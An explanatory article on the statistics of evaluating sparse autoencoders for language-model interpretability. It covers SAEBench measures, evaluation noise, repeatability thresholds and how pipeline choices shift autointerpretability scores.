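# Statistical standards for reporting results of unsupervised interpretability methods in language models

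## What these methods do and where their scores can vary

Unsupervised interpretability methods look for structure inside a language model without labels for what to find. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the numbers a model computes as it processes text into parts, many of which a person can recognise. New versions appear often, and the paper introducing each one usually reports a higher score than the previous version's. Statistical standards for these reports are rules for judging whether a gain comes from the method or could have come from a lucky training run or a small evaluation sample.

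A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Later layers receive these vectors rather than the text, so any information the model has extracted from a sentence, such as its language or tone, must be encoded in them.

Most numbers in the vector do not stand for a single concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe single neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no visible connection between them. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that the model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that goes with a concept. Barez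 and colleagues do not treat the superposition hypothesis as settled, since neurons can end up with mixed meanings for other reasons.

Unsupervised methods analyse a model's activations without labelled examples, and people work out afterwards what the resulting parts respond to. A sparse autoencoder yields thousands of parts, while other methods search for a single direction, such as one that separates true statements from false ones. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from activations. Training a probe requires labelled examples, such as French and non-French texts, so this approach finds only concepts that somebody thought to label.

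### The sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ entries. The autoencoder has $m$ units, called latents, and $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. An encoder computes one number per latent, a sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

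Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, which detects something in $x$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which writes that something back. In the original design, training adjusts the weights $W$ and the biases $b$ to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

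The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Researchers want to keep $L_0$, the number of active latents, small, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. They penalize the sum of absolute values instead. However, halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves this penalty without changing the output. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one.

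The common variants differ mainly in the sparsity rule:

- ReLU autoencoders use $z_i = \max(0, a_i)$ with the penalty above, which also shrinks the values of latents that ought to be active.
- TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ largest entries of $a$ and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty.
- BatchTopK autoencoders keep the $Bk$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ activations, which lets complex inputs use more latents and simple ones fewer, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, describe.
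- JumpReLU autoencoders set $z_i = a_i$ if $a_i > \tau_i$ and zero otherwise, with a learned threshold $\tau_i$ for each latent.
- Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller sets of latents inside the full set, in order to learn broad and narrow features together; the nesting can go with a rule such as BatchTopK.

### What a claimed gain looks like

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, name this lack of a ground truth as the main obstacle to judging autoencoders. Researchers therefore support a claimed gain indirectly, by showing that method B scores higher than method A on some measure that should correlate with good features, ideally at the same $L_0$. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes progress in the field as a series of these small comparisons, each testing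 a change such as a different penalty or a new activation function, with later work building on whichever variant won. If noise decided an early comparison, the error carries over into the later ones.

Most of the measures in use come from one test suite, *SAEBench*. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used it to score more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. They trained autoencoders of seven designs, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. The Matryoshka design scored best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity, but reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK. A claim that one method beats another therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. Karvonen and colleagues also note that, in the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could in theory reconstruct activations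 perfectly and explain nothing.

Reconstruction error is the mean squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. A companion score, loss recovered, comes from putting $\hat{x}$ into the running model in place of $x$ and measuring how well the model still predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's prediction loss with the original activation, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. A value of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means that it is as bad as setting the activation to zero.

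*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a human-labelled concept. For each latent, the procedure subtracts its mean value on negative examples from its mean on positive ones. It keeps the $k$ latents with the largest differences, fits a logistic regression (a standard yes-or-no classifier) to them, and reports accuracy on unseen texts. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that a single latent is almost enough to recognise the concept. SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts per task.

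A later addition to the suite, *sae-probes*, replaces the five datasets with the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The tasks range from identifying front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the test sets average 1,945 examples. *sae-probes* also sets the strength of the probe's penalty by cross-validation (trial fits on parts of the training data), whereas a fixed strength can suit one task but not another. Papers also report different metrics from the same probes. Kantamneni and colleagues use AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, while others use accuracy.

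The *autointerpretability score* measures how well one language model's description of a latent lets another predict where the latent is active. In SAEBench, the first model receives texts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes the description. The second model, the judge, receives fourteen unmarked sequences, ten random and four chosen because they activate the latent, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. Random sequences rarely activate a given latent, so a judge that predicted no activation for all fourteen would score about 0.71, which narrows the useful range of scores.

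*RAVEL* tests whether editing the latents can change one fact about an entity without changing its other facts. Researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and put the altered reconstruction back into the model. The cause score is high if the model now places Paris in Japan, and the isolation score is high if it still gives French as the language. The main score, disentanglement, is the average of the two. A mask fitted on 7,000 examples selects the latents to copy, so computing the score involves a small training process.

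*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one case its training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender separates the two classes as well as profession does. Researchers then set to zero the $N$ latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

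where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ that of a classifier trained directly on profession. A score of 1 means that removing the latents closed the whole gap.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one classifier per class, such as one for each profession. For each class, researchers zero the $N$ most relevant latents and measure the drop in every classifier's accuracy. They subtract the average drop for the other classifiers from the drop for the class's own classifier, and the score is the average of these differences over all classes. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the others' by 1 point on average, the difference for dentists is 0.09. SCR and TPP scores both depend strongly on $N$, so they are hard to interpret when $N$ isn't reported.

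### Where chance enters

Suppose a paper reports a sparse probing score of 0.80 for method A and 0.82 for method B. Each score depends on a series of random draws and decisions, any of which could have been different.

| Level | What differs from one repeat to the next |
|---|---|
| Training seed | The starting weights and, in some setups, the order of the data |
| Training data and length | The texts that supply the activations, and how many tokens of them |
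| Checkpoint | The point in a training run at which researchers save and score the autoencoder |
| Latents and texts sampled | The 1,000 latents, out of perhaps 65,000, that receive a score, and the passages that test them |
| Evaluation datasets | The concepts the score covers: two datasets for SCR and TPP, five for sparse probing, 113 for sae-probes |
| Probe fitting | The split into training and test examples, the batches, the strength of the penalty |
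| Judge model | The description of a latent and the yes-or-no answers, which can change even for the same latent |

Some of these sources of variation are random and change when the code is run with another seed. Researchers deliberately fix others, such as the evaluation datasets, the judge model and the training length, so rerunning the code with new seeds doesn't show how different choices would have affected the scores.

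An evaluation seed controls several sources of variation at once. When Chanin rescored the same finished autoencoder under new seeds, sampling, probe fitting and judging together changed the scores. To separate two of these effects for autointerpretability, Chanin added a version that scores the same 1,000 latents every time, so that only the language models' answers can vary. SAEBench requires its measures to be deterministic. This makes a score repeatable but no closer to the average over seeds, and repeating the evaluation doesn't show how far from that average the score is.

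It also matters exactly what changes between training seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the starting weights, keeping the data and their order fixed, and still got partly different features. The SAEBench autoencoders also saw identical data in identical order. This is sensible for comparing designs because it removes one unwanted difference, but the results don't measure how much a different order would have changed the scores.

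Barez and colleagues conclude that when two variants differ by less than two runs of the same variant with different seeds, researchers cannot confidently attribute the difference to the design. They add that few published comparisons have dealt with this rigorously.

### Error bars and what they cover

A small invented example illustrates the statistical terms. Researchers score method A five times and get 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. They score method B five times and get 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84. The mean is 0.80 for method A and 0.82 for method B.

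The standard deviation measures how far single scores scatter around their mean. For $n$ scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with mean $\bar{y}$ it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \bar{y})^2},$$

which comes to 0.016 for each method. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean itself and equals $s/\sqrt{n}$, here 0.007. Papers print sometimes one and sometimes the other after a "±" sign. With five scores the two differ by a factor of more than two, so a reader has to know which it is.

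If the whole study were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals computed from it would contain the true mean. The interval is usually $\bar{y} \pm t \cdot s/\sqrt{n}$. For large samples $t$ is about 1.96, but five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation $s$, so $t$ rises to 2.78. The intervals are 0.78 to 0.82 for A and 0.80 to 0.84 for B.

The difference between the means, 0.02, has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.007^2 + 0.007^2} \approx 0.010$, so it is two standard errors from zero. An ordinary two-sample t-test gives a p-value of 0.08, which is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the true means were equal. People often misread the p-value as the probability that A and B are equally good. The usual convention requires a p-value below 0.05, so the five scores per method do not establish a gain.

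They do not rule one out either. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists. If B is better by 0.02 and single scores scatter as they do here, five scores per method give a power of roughly 0.4, so the researchers would miss the gain more often than not. Low power also means that a study that does pass the test will overstate the gain, because at this scatter the observed gap must exceed 0.023 to pass.

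All of this arithmetic is the same whatever the five scores are, and what the result means depends entirely on what they are. If they come from five training runs per method, the p-value of 0.08 bears on the methods. If they come from rescoring one saved autoencoder per method under five evaluation seeds, it bears on those two saved autoencoders, and a second training run of A might well land at 0.83. Suppose researchers carry out $r$ training runs and score each of them $m$ times. With independent noise at the two levels, the variance of the method's mean score (the square of its standard error) is

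$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{r\,m},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ that between evaluations of one run. Raising $m$ shrinks only the second term. A team with a single run can rescore it a thousand times and print an error bar too thin to see, and the first term will be as large as before.

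The spread of a probing score over 113 datasets indicates how much the average might change with another collection of similar datasets, but not how much it might change with another training seed. An error bar reflects only what varied between the repeated measurements, such as the dataset or the seed, so its caption should say what that was.

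## How much a score moves when the same autoencoder is evaluated again

Of the sources of chance listed above, evaluation takes the least compute to study because it requires no training. Chanin rescored an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 language models. The autoencoder has about 65,000 latents, uses a JumpReLU sparsity rule, and works on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a model with roughly two billion parameters.

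Chanin ran six SAEBench evaluations five times each on an autoencoder with fixed weights, so any differences between an evaluation's five scores come from the evaluation seed. The evaluation code can store activations and reuse them in later runs, but Chanin turned this off because reuse would have made the runs less independent.

The table lists the results for selected measures. Relative noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The smallest reliable difference is the gap between two single scores that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time. For SCR and TPP, "top-10" means that the evaluation zeroes out $N = 10$ latents.

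| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
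| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |

The values in the last column span a factor of about twenty. A gap of 0.02, as in the invented comparison of 0.80 with 0.82, is much larger than the noise on sae-probes, slightly larger than the noise on the autointerpretability score, and much smaller than the noise on sparse probing with a single latent ($k = 1$). Chanin includes sparse probing among the measures that need only one evaluation in almost any plausible comparison. That is hard to accept at $k = 1$, because Karvonen and colleagues, who focus their analysis on that setting, found that sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range.

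Karvonen and colleagues report that the Matryoshka design beat the others on SCR by 30 to 40%. On a score of 0.174, a 30% gain is 0.052, well above the threshold of 0.031. Noise in the evaluation could not easily produce a gain that large, though the measure may have other problems.

RAVEL's disentanglement score is the average of its cause and isolation scores, but it varies much less than either. Cause and isolation have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013 if their errors were independent. The actual figure is 0.001 because when cause comes out high in a run, isolation comes out low by nearly the same amount. This is probably because each run fits a new mask, and a mask that copies more latents changes the target fact more often but also disturbs more of the other facts. The errors don't cancel in a paper that reports cause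 alone, so it needs a gap of 0.075 between scores instead of 0.004.

Chanin repeated the experiment on three more autoencoders: a Gemma Scope autoencoder from the same layer with about 16,000 latents, one for GPT-2 small, and one for Llama-3.1-8B. Chanin ran RAVEL only on the two Gemma autoencoders, because SAEBench's version has entities and prompts written for Gemma-2-2b. On all four autoencoders, sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerpretability had relative noise of about 1% or less, while SCR and TPP were much noisier.

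The SAEBench team had also published its own scores for the smaller Gemma autoencoder, which provide an outside check. Most differed from Chanin's five-run means by 0.012 or less, but on SCR top-500 the team had 0.344 and Chanin 0.302, a difference of 0.042 for the same evaluation of the same autoencoder. Chanin describes all these differences as well within one standard deviation, which is wrong for SCR top-500 (standard deviation 0.037) and for autointerpretability (a difference of 0.008 against a standard deviation of 0.003). Both differences are still compatible with noise, because a single score and a five-run mean must differ by about three standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level.

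### Why TPP is so noisy when few latents are removed

With $N$ between 2 and 20, TPP has relative noise of 14 to 42% on the two Gemma autoencoders. Chanin attributes this to the score being close to zero. TPP is the difference between two drops in accuracy, and zeroing two latents out of 65,000 barely affects any classifier. At $N = 2$, the mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.001, which gives relative noise of 19%. Each classifier is tested on 1,000 texts, so a difference of 0.005 amounts to about five texts, and a fresh sample or a slightly different fit can easily change the outcome for one of them.

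This accounts for only part of the noise. The standard deviation also grows with $N$, from 0.001 at $N = 2$ to 0.010 at $N = 10$ and 0.021 at $N = 50$. At $N = 20$, the GPT-2 autoencoder's score of 0.039 is close to the larger Gemma autoencoder's 0.045, but its relative noise is 3.5%, compared with 36% for Gemma. The choice of latents may be one cause. The evaluation selects them with a trained probe, so a new fit can change which ones are selected. When only ten or twenty are selected, gaining or losing one influential latent could shift the score noticeably.

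Relative noise can mislead a reader who wants to compare two autoencoders. It falls from 39% at $N = 10$ to 2.8% at $N = 500$ because the score is higher at $N = 500$. The standard deviation is 0.010 in both cases, so the smallest reliable difference is also the same, at 0.039. At $N = 10$ the Gemma autoencoder scores 0.025, so a competitor would need to score 0.064, more than two and a half times as much, for a single evaluation of each to distinguish them reliably.

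### Deriving the smallest reliable difference

Suppose researchers evaluate autoencoders A and B once each and get the scores $y_A$ and $y_B$. Each score is the autoencoder's long-run average over evaluation seeds plus some noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Because the two noise terms are independent, their variances add:

$$\Delta = y_A - y_B, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2.$$

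The standard deviation of the difference is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the two long-run averages are equal, the difference exceeds $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2} \approx 2.77\,\sigma$, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Testing laboratories have long called this quantity the "repeatability limit". Bozonnet (2022) writes in *Estimating the repeatability limit* that two measurements made under the same conditions should differ by less than 2.8 standard deviations.

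That would be the answer if $\sigma$ were known. Chanin has only an estimate of it, the standard deviation $s$ of five scores. An estimate from five scores has four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scores, because the mean comes from the same data. The ratio $\Delta/(s\sqrt{2})$ then follows a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its cut-off is 2.776 instead of 1.96:

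$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Having only five runs thus raises the threshold by about 40%.

A gap of 0.005 on sae-probes at $k = 5$ falls short of the threshold, which is $3.93 \times 0.002 \approx 0.008$ for a standard deviation of 0.002. That standard deviation is rounded and could be as low as 0.0015, but the threshold would still be about 0.006. A gap of 0.05 on SCR top-500 also falls short, because the standard deviation there is 0.022 and the threshold is $3.93 \times 0.022 \approx 0.086$. The p-values are about 0.15 for sae-probes and 0.18 for SCR top-500, so a lead of 0.05 on SCR top-500 is slightly weaker evidence than a lead of 0.005 on sae-probes.

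### Averaging several evaluations

Researchers can lower the threshold by evaluating each autoencoder $S$ times and comparing the means. This divides the variance of the difference by $S$, giving $2\sigma^2/S$. They can also estimate $\sigma$ from their own $2S$ scores, by pooling the scatter around each autoencoder's mean. NIST's *t test*, a reference page from the US standards institute, gives the test for two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, with $n_1 + n_2 - 2$ degrees of freedom. For two groups of size $S$ the threshold becomes

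$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\cdot s\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}.$$

Chanin states this formula correctly but gives its values as roughly $1.6\,s$ for three evaluations and $1.0\,s$ for five. The correct values are $2.27\,s$ and $1.46\,s$.

| Evaluations per autoencoder, $S$ | Degrees of freedom | $t$ | Threshold from the formula | Value Chanin prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.303 | $4.30\,s$ | – |
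| 3 | 4 | 2.776 | $2.27\,s$ | $1.6\,s$ |
| 5 | 8 | 2.306 | $1.46\,s$ | $1.0\,s$ |
| 10 | 18 | 2.101 | $0.94\,s$ | – |

The printed values match the formula without its factor of $\sqrt{2}$, since $2.776/\sqrt{3} = 1.60$ and $2.306/\sqrt{5} = 1.03$. The single-evaluation threshold of $3.93\,s$ includes the factor, so the error does not affect the thresholds in the first table. The invented comparison of five scores per method confirms the error, because it had a standard deviation of 0.016 and required a gap of 0.023, which is $1.46\,s$ rather than $1.03\,s$.

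A team that used $1.6\,s$ as the threshold with three evaluations per autoencoder would declare a difference between two equally good autoencoders about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With $1.0\,s$ and five evaluations, it would do so about 15% of the time. On SCR top-500, where $s = 0.022$, three evaluations each lower the threshold to 0.050, whereas the printed $1.6\,s$ would give 0.035. The gap of 0.05 from the example therefore about equals the threshold. Five evaluations each lower the threshold to 0.032, which the gap comfortably exceeds. On sae-probes, three evaluations each are just enough to detect the gap of 0.005, because the threshold drops to 0.0045. Both results assume that the standard deviation in the new evaluations is the same as in Chanin's.

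The threshold for $S = 2$ is higher than the $3.93\,s$ for a single evaluation because two scores per autoencoder give a poor estimate of $\sigma$, while the single-evaluation threshold uses an $s$ estimated from five earlier runs. Researchers can also use that earlier $s$ when they evaluate each autoencoder more than once. There are then still four degrees of freedom, and the threshold is $2.78\,s$ for two evaluations each and $1.76\,s$ for five. This is only valid if the new autoencoders are as noisy as the one used to estimate $s$.

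### How far the thresholds can be trusted

A gap that passes these thresholds is evidence that the two trained autoencoders would still score differently under new evaluation seeds, but the gap might not persist if both were retrained. A score can also be very repeatable without measuring what it is meant to measure.

Five runs also give an imprecise estimate of the noise. The 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ is about $0.6\,s$ to $2.9\,s$, or 0.013 to 0.063 for SCR top-500. The t-distribution accounts for this uncertainty only on average over all the sets of five runs Chanin might have obtained, but everyone who applies the published 0.086 relies on the same five. If the true $\sigma$ is at the upper end of the interval, two equally good autoencoders will differ by more than 0.086 about one time in three. If it is at the lower end, they will almost never differ by that much, and researchers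 will dismiss real gains.

The noise may also differ between autoencoders. Chanin puts the variation at up to about twofold and gives SCR top-10 as an example, with a standard deviation of 0.005 on the GPT-2 autoencoder and 0.009 on the smaller Gemma one. With five runs each, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Even if all four autoencoders were equally noisy, the largest of the four estimates would be at least 4.5 times the smallest in one experiment out of twenty. Chanin's full results, however, contain much larger differences than twofold:

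| Standard deviation over five runs | Gemma, 65,000 latents | Gemma, 16,000 latents | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
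| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

For SCR top-500, the largest figure is more than eight times the smallest. The smallest reliable difference would be about 0.03 on the Llama autoencoder and 0.24 on the GPT-2 one, whose mean score is only 0.222, so no single threshold works for both. For autointerpretability, the four figures are close enough that the threshold of 0.016 is a reasonable rule of thumb for all of them.

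Unequal noise also makes the formula for $S$ evaluations less reliable, because it pools the scatter of both autoencoders into one $s$. MacEwan University's textbook chapter *Two-Sample t Test and t Interval Based on Two Independent Samples* warns that the pooled test gives poor results unless the two standard deviations are close, and recommends the non-pooled version by default. The non-pooled version uses $\sqrt{s_A^2/S + s_B^2/S}$ as the standard error of the difference. Because it estimates a separate standard deviation for each autoencoder, it requires at least two evaluations of each, and preferably more.

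## How many latents, texts and datasets an evaluation needs

Researchers can measure an autoencoder's evaluation noise by rescoring it repeatedly, but they can also predict the noise from the sample size, which lets them choose the size before running the evaluation. For example, an autointerpretability score is an average over $n$ random latents, so its standard error is $\sigma_{\text{latent}}/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_{\text{latent}}$ is the standard deviation of individual latents' scores. Halving the standard error therefore requires four times as many latents.

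### From 1,000 latents to 200

Chanin's audit allows a rough test of this rule. On the Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, the scores from five evaluations, each using 1,000 random latents, had a standard deviation of 0.003. This implies a standard deviation of $0.003 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.095$ for a single latent's score. Scores from evaluations of 200 latents should then have a standard deviation of $0.095/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.007$.

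In a later experiment, Chanin scored only 200 latents to save compute. He ran three repeats each for the original autoencoder, a copy with a shuffled decoder and a version with random weights, and the standard deviations were 0.010, 0.005 and 0.012 respectively. These fit the prediction, but three repeats are a weak test, because if the true value is 0.007, 95% of estimates will fall between 0.001 and 0.013. The shuffled copy helps a little, because this score depends only on the encoder, which shuffling the decoder leaves unchanged. The copy therefore in effect supplies three more repeats of the original, and pooling the two sets gives a standard deviation of 0.008.

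The mean was 0.790 with 200 latents, for both the original and the shuffled copy, and 0.820 with 1,000. A smaller random sample makes an average noisier but doesn't systematically lower it, and the difference is too large to be chance. Chanin attributes the difference to the reduced configuration as a whole, so some setting other than the number of latents probably changed too.

The spread of 0.095 also gives the smallest reliable difference between two single evaluations, using the multiplier of 3.93 from the previous section:

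| Latents scored | Standard deviation of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0067 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.012 |
| 4,000 | 0.0015 | 0.006 |

A team that expects a gain of 0.02 therefore can't establish it with 200 latents and one evaluation of each autoencoder. The team can find this out without repeating the evaluation, because the standard deviation of the latent scores within one evaluation, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, estimates the standard error. This estimate leaves out only errors that all latents share, such as those caused by a badly worded judge prompt.

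### Sampling noise and judge noise

Chanin's version with fixed latents helps separate sampling noise from judge noise, because only the language models' output varies. On the Gemma autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, the standard deviation was 0.004 with fresh latents and 0.002 with fixed ones. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.004^2 - 0.002^2} \approx 0.0035$ from the choice of latents, which accounts for three quarters of the total variance. On the smaller Gemma autoencoder, both figures were 0.003, so sampling made no visible contribution. Over all four autoencoders in the audit, the language models account for about half of the variance, though rounded figures from five runs each don't support a more exact estimate.

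Scoring more latents reduces both the noise from sampling latents and the noise from the judge, because every latent gets its own description and predictions. Asking the judge again about the same latents reduces only the judge's noise. Using the same set of latents in every run makes a score more repeatable but no more accurate. On the two Gemma autoencoders, the fixed set scored 0.007 and 0.009 higher than the average of the random sets.

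The score of any one latent is much less certain than the average. It is based on fourteen yes-or-no predictions, so at 82% accuracy its standard error is about $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18/14} \approx 0.10$, which is as large as the entire spread inferred above. An evaluation can therefore estimate an autoencoder's average score precisely but be nearly useless for ranking its latents.

### What happens when the pipeline changes

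Chanin kept the evaluation procedure the same throughout, whereas van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of it at a time. They worked with Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model with eight billion parameters. On each they scored a BatchTopK autoencoder, aiming for about 250 active latents per experiment, with four kinds of autointerpretability score:

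- Simulation: the judge predicts how strongly the latent responds, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
- Detection: the judge decides which texts activate the latent. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance. Of the four, this is closest to the SAEBench score.
- Fuzzing: the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the latent responds to.
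- Purity: the judge rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score measures whether the texts with the highest ratings also activate the latent most.

The study varied four parts of the pipeline. The first experiment used texts from four corpora: the Pile (the mixed web text used in training the autoencoders), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. The second used five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that most strongly activate a latent. In the third, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini each wrote the descriptions. The fourth scored three rewordings of every description alongside the original. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. For comparison, the study also scored a Matryoshka and a ReLU autoencoder on each model.

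They then estimated how much of the variance in scores each source explains, in percent:

| Score and model | Corpus | Draw of texts | Describing model | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection, Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection, Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
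| Fuzzing, Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity, Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Purity, Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

In every row, the four pipeline choices together outweigh the design of the autoencoder, and so does the corpus alone. The figures are approximate. The paper's text gives somewhat different ones, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in the first row. The shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out the differences between latents, which the paper's statistical model includes as a term. The shares also depend on which alternatives the researchers tried. For example, the corpus share might well be smaller without GitHub code among the corpora.

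The large shares for draws are suspect. On Pythia, the mean simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With 239 latents, independent sampling would move the mean by only about 0.02. On Apertus, a different model with a different autoencoder, the means followed nearly the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Purity also follows a similar pattern across draws on both models. Something common to all latents must have changed from one draw to the next. Perhaps a single random seed picked the same ranks from every latent's list of 100 texts. If so, the shares of 47 to 63% reflect a quirk of this experiment more than the sensitivity of the scores to sampling. The shifts are also hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that mean scores are stable across most conditions.

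Detection behaved as the formula for the standard error predicts. Its five means had a standard deviation of 0.007 on Pythia and 0.002 on Apertus, and the number of latents implies about 0.004 for both. The scores of single latents were another matter. Van der Ben and colleagues measured their stability with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2},$$

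the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between latents, as opposed to changes in the same latent's score. For detection it was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus across draws, but 0.82 and 0.93 across rewordings. On Pythia, the ten best latents in one draw had on average about one member in common with the ten best in another, while two wordings agreed on about nine. Anyone who picks out latents by their score is therefore relying largely on the draw.

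One Pythia latent responds to algebraic equations, and the describing model gave it almost the same description in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so similar descriptions do not guarantee similar scores. Fuzzing had an ICC below 0.3 even across rewordings, but its mean scores were all between 0.51 and 0.57. The judge did little better than chance, so there were few real differences between latents to measure.

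### When scores from different papers are comparable

The study also shows, by accident, how comparisons between papers can mislead. In its comparison of designs on Apertus, the BatchTopK autoencoder had a mean detection score of 0.700, the Matryoshka one 0.619 and the ReLU one 0.618. In its comparison of describing models, the same BatchTopK autoencoder scored only 0.617, with nominally the same corpus, describing model and judge. If the two BatchTopK scores had come from different papers, a reader could have mistaken the difference of 0.08 for an improvement in the autoencoder. The cause of that difference is unknown, and it may also explain the gap between BatchTopK and the other two designs.

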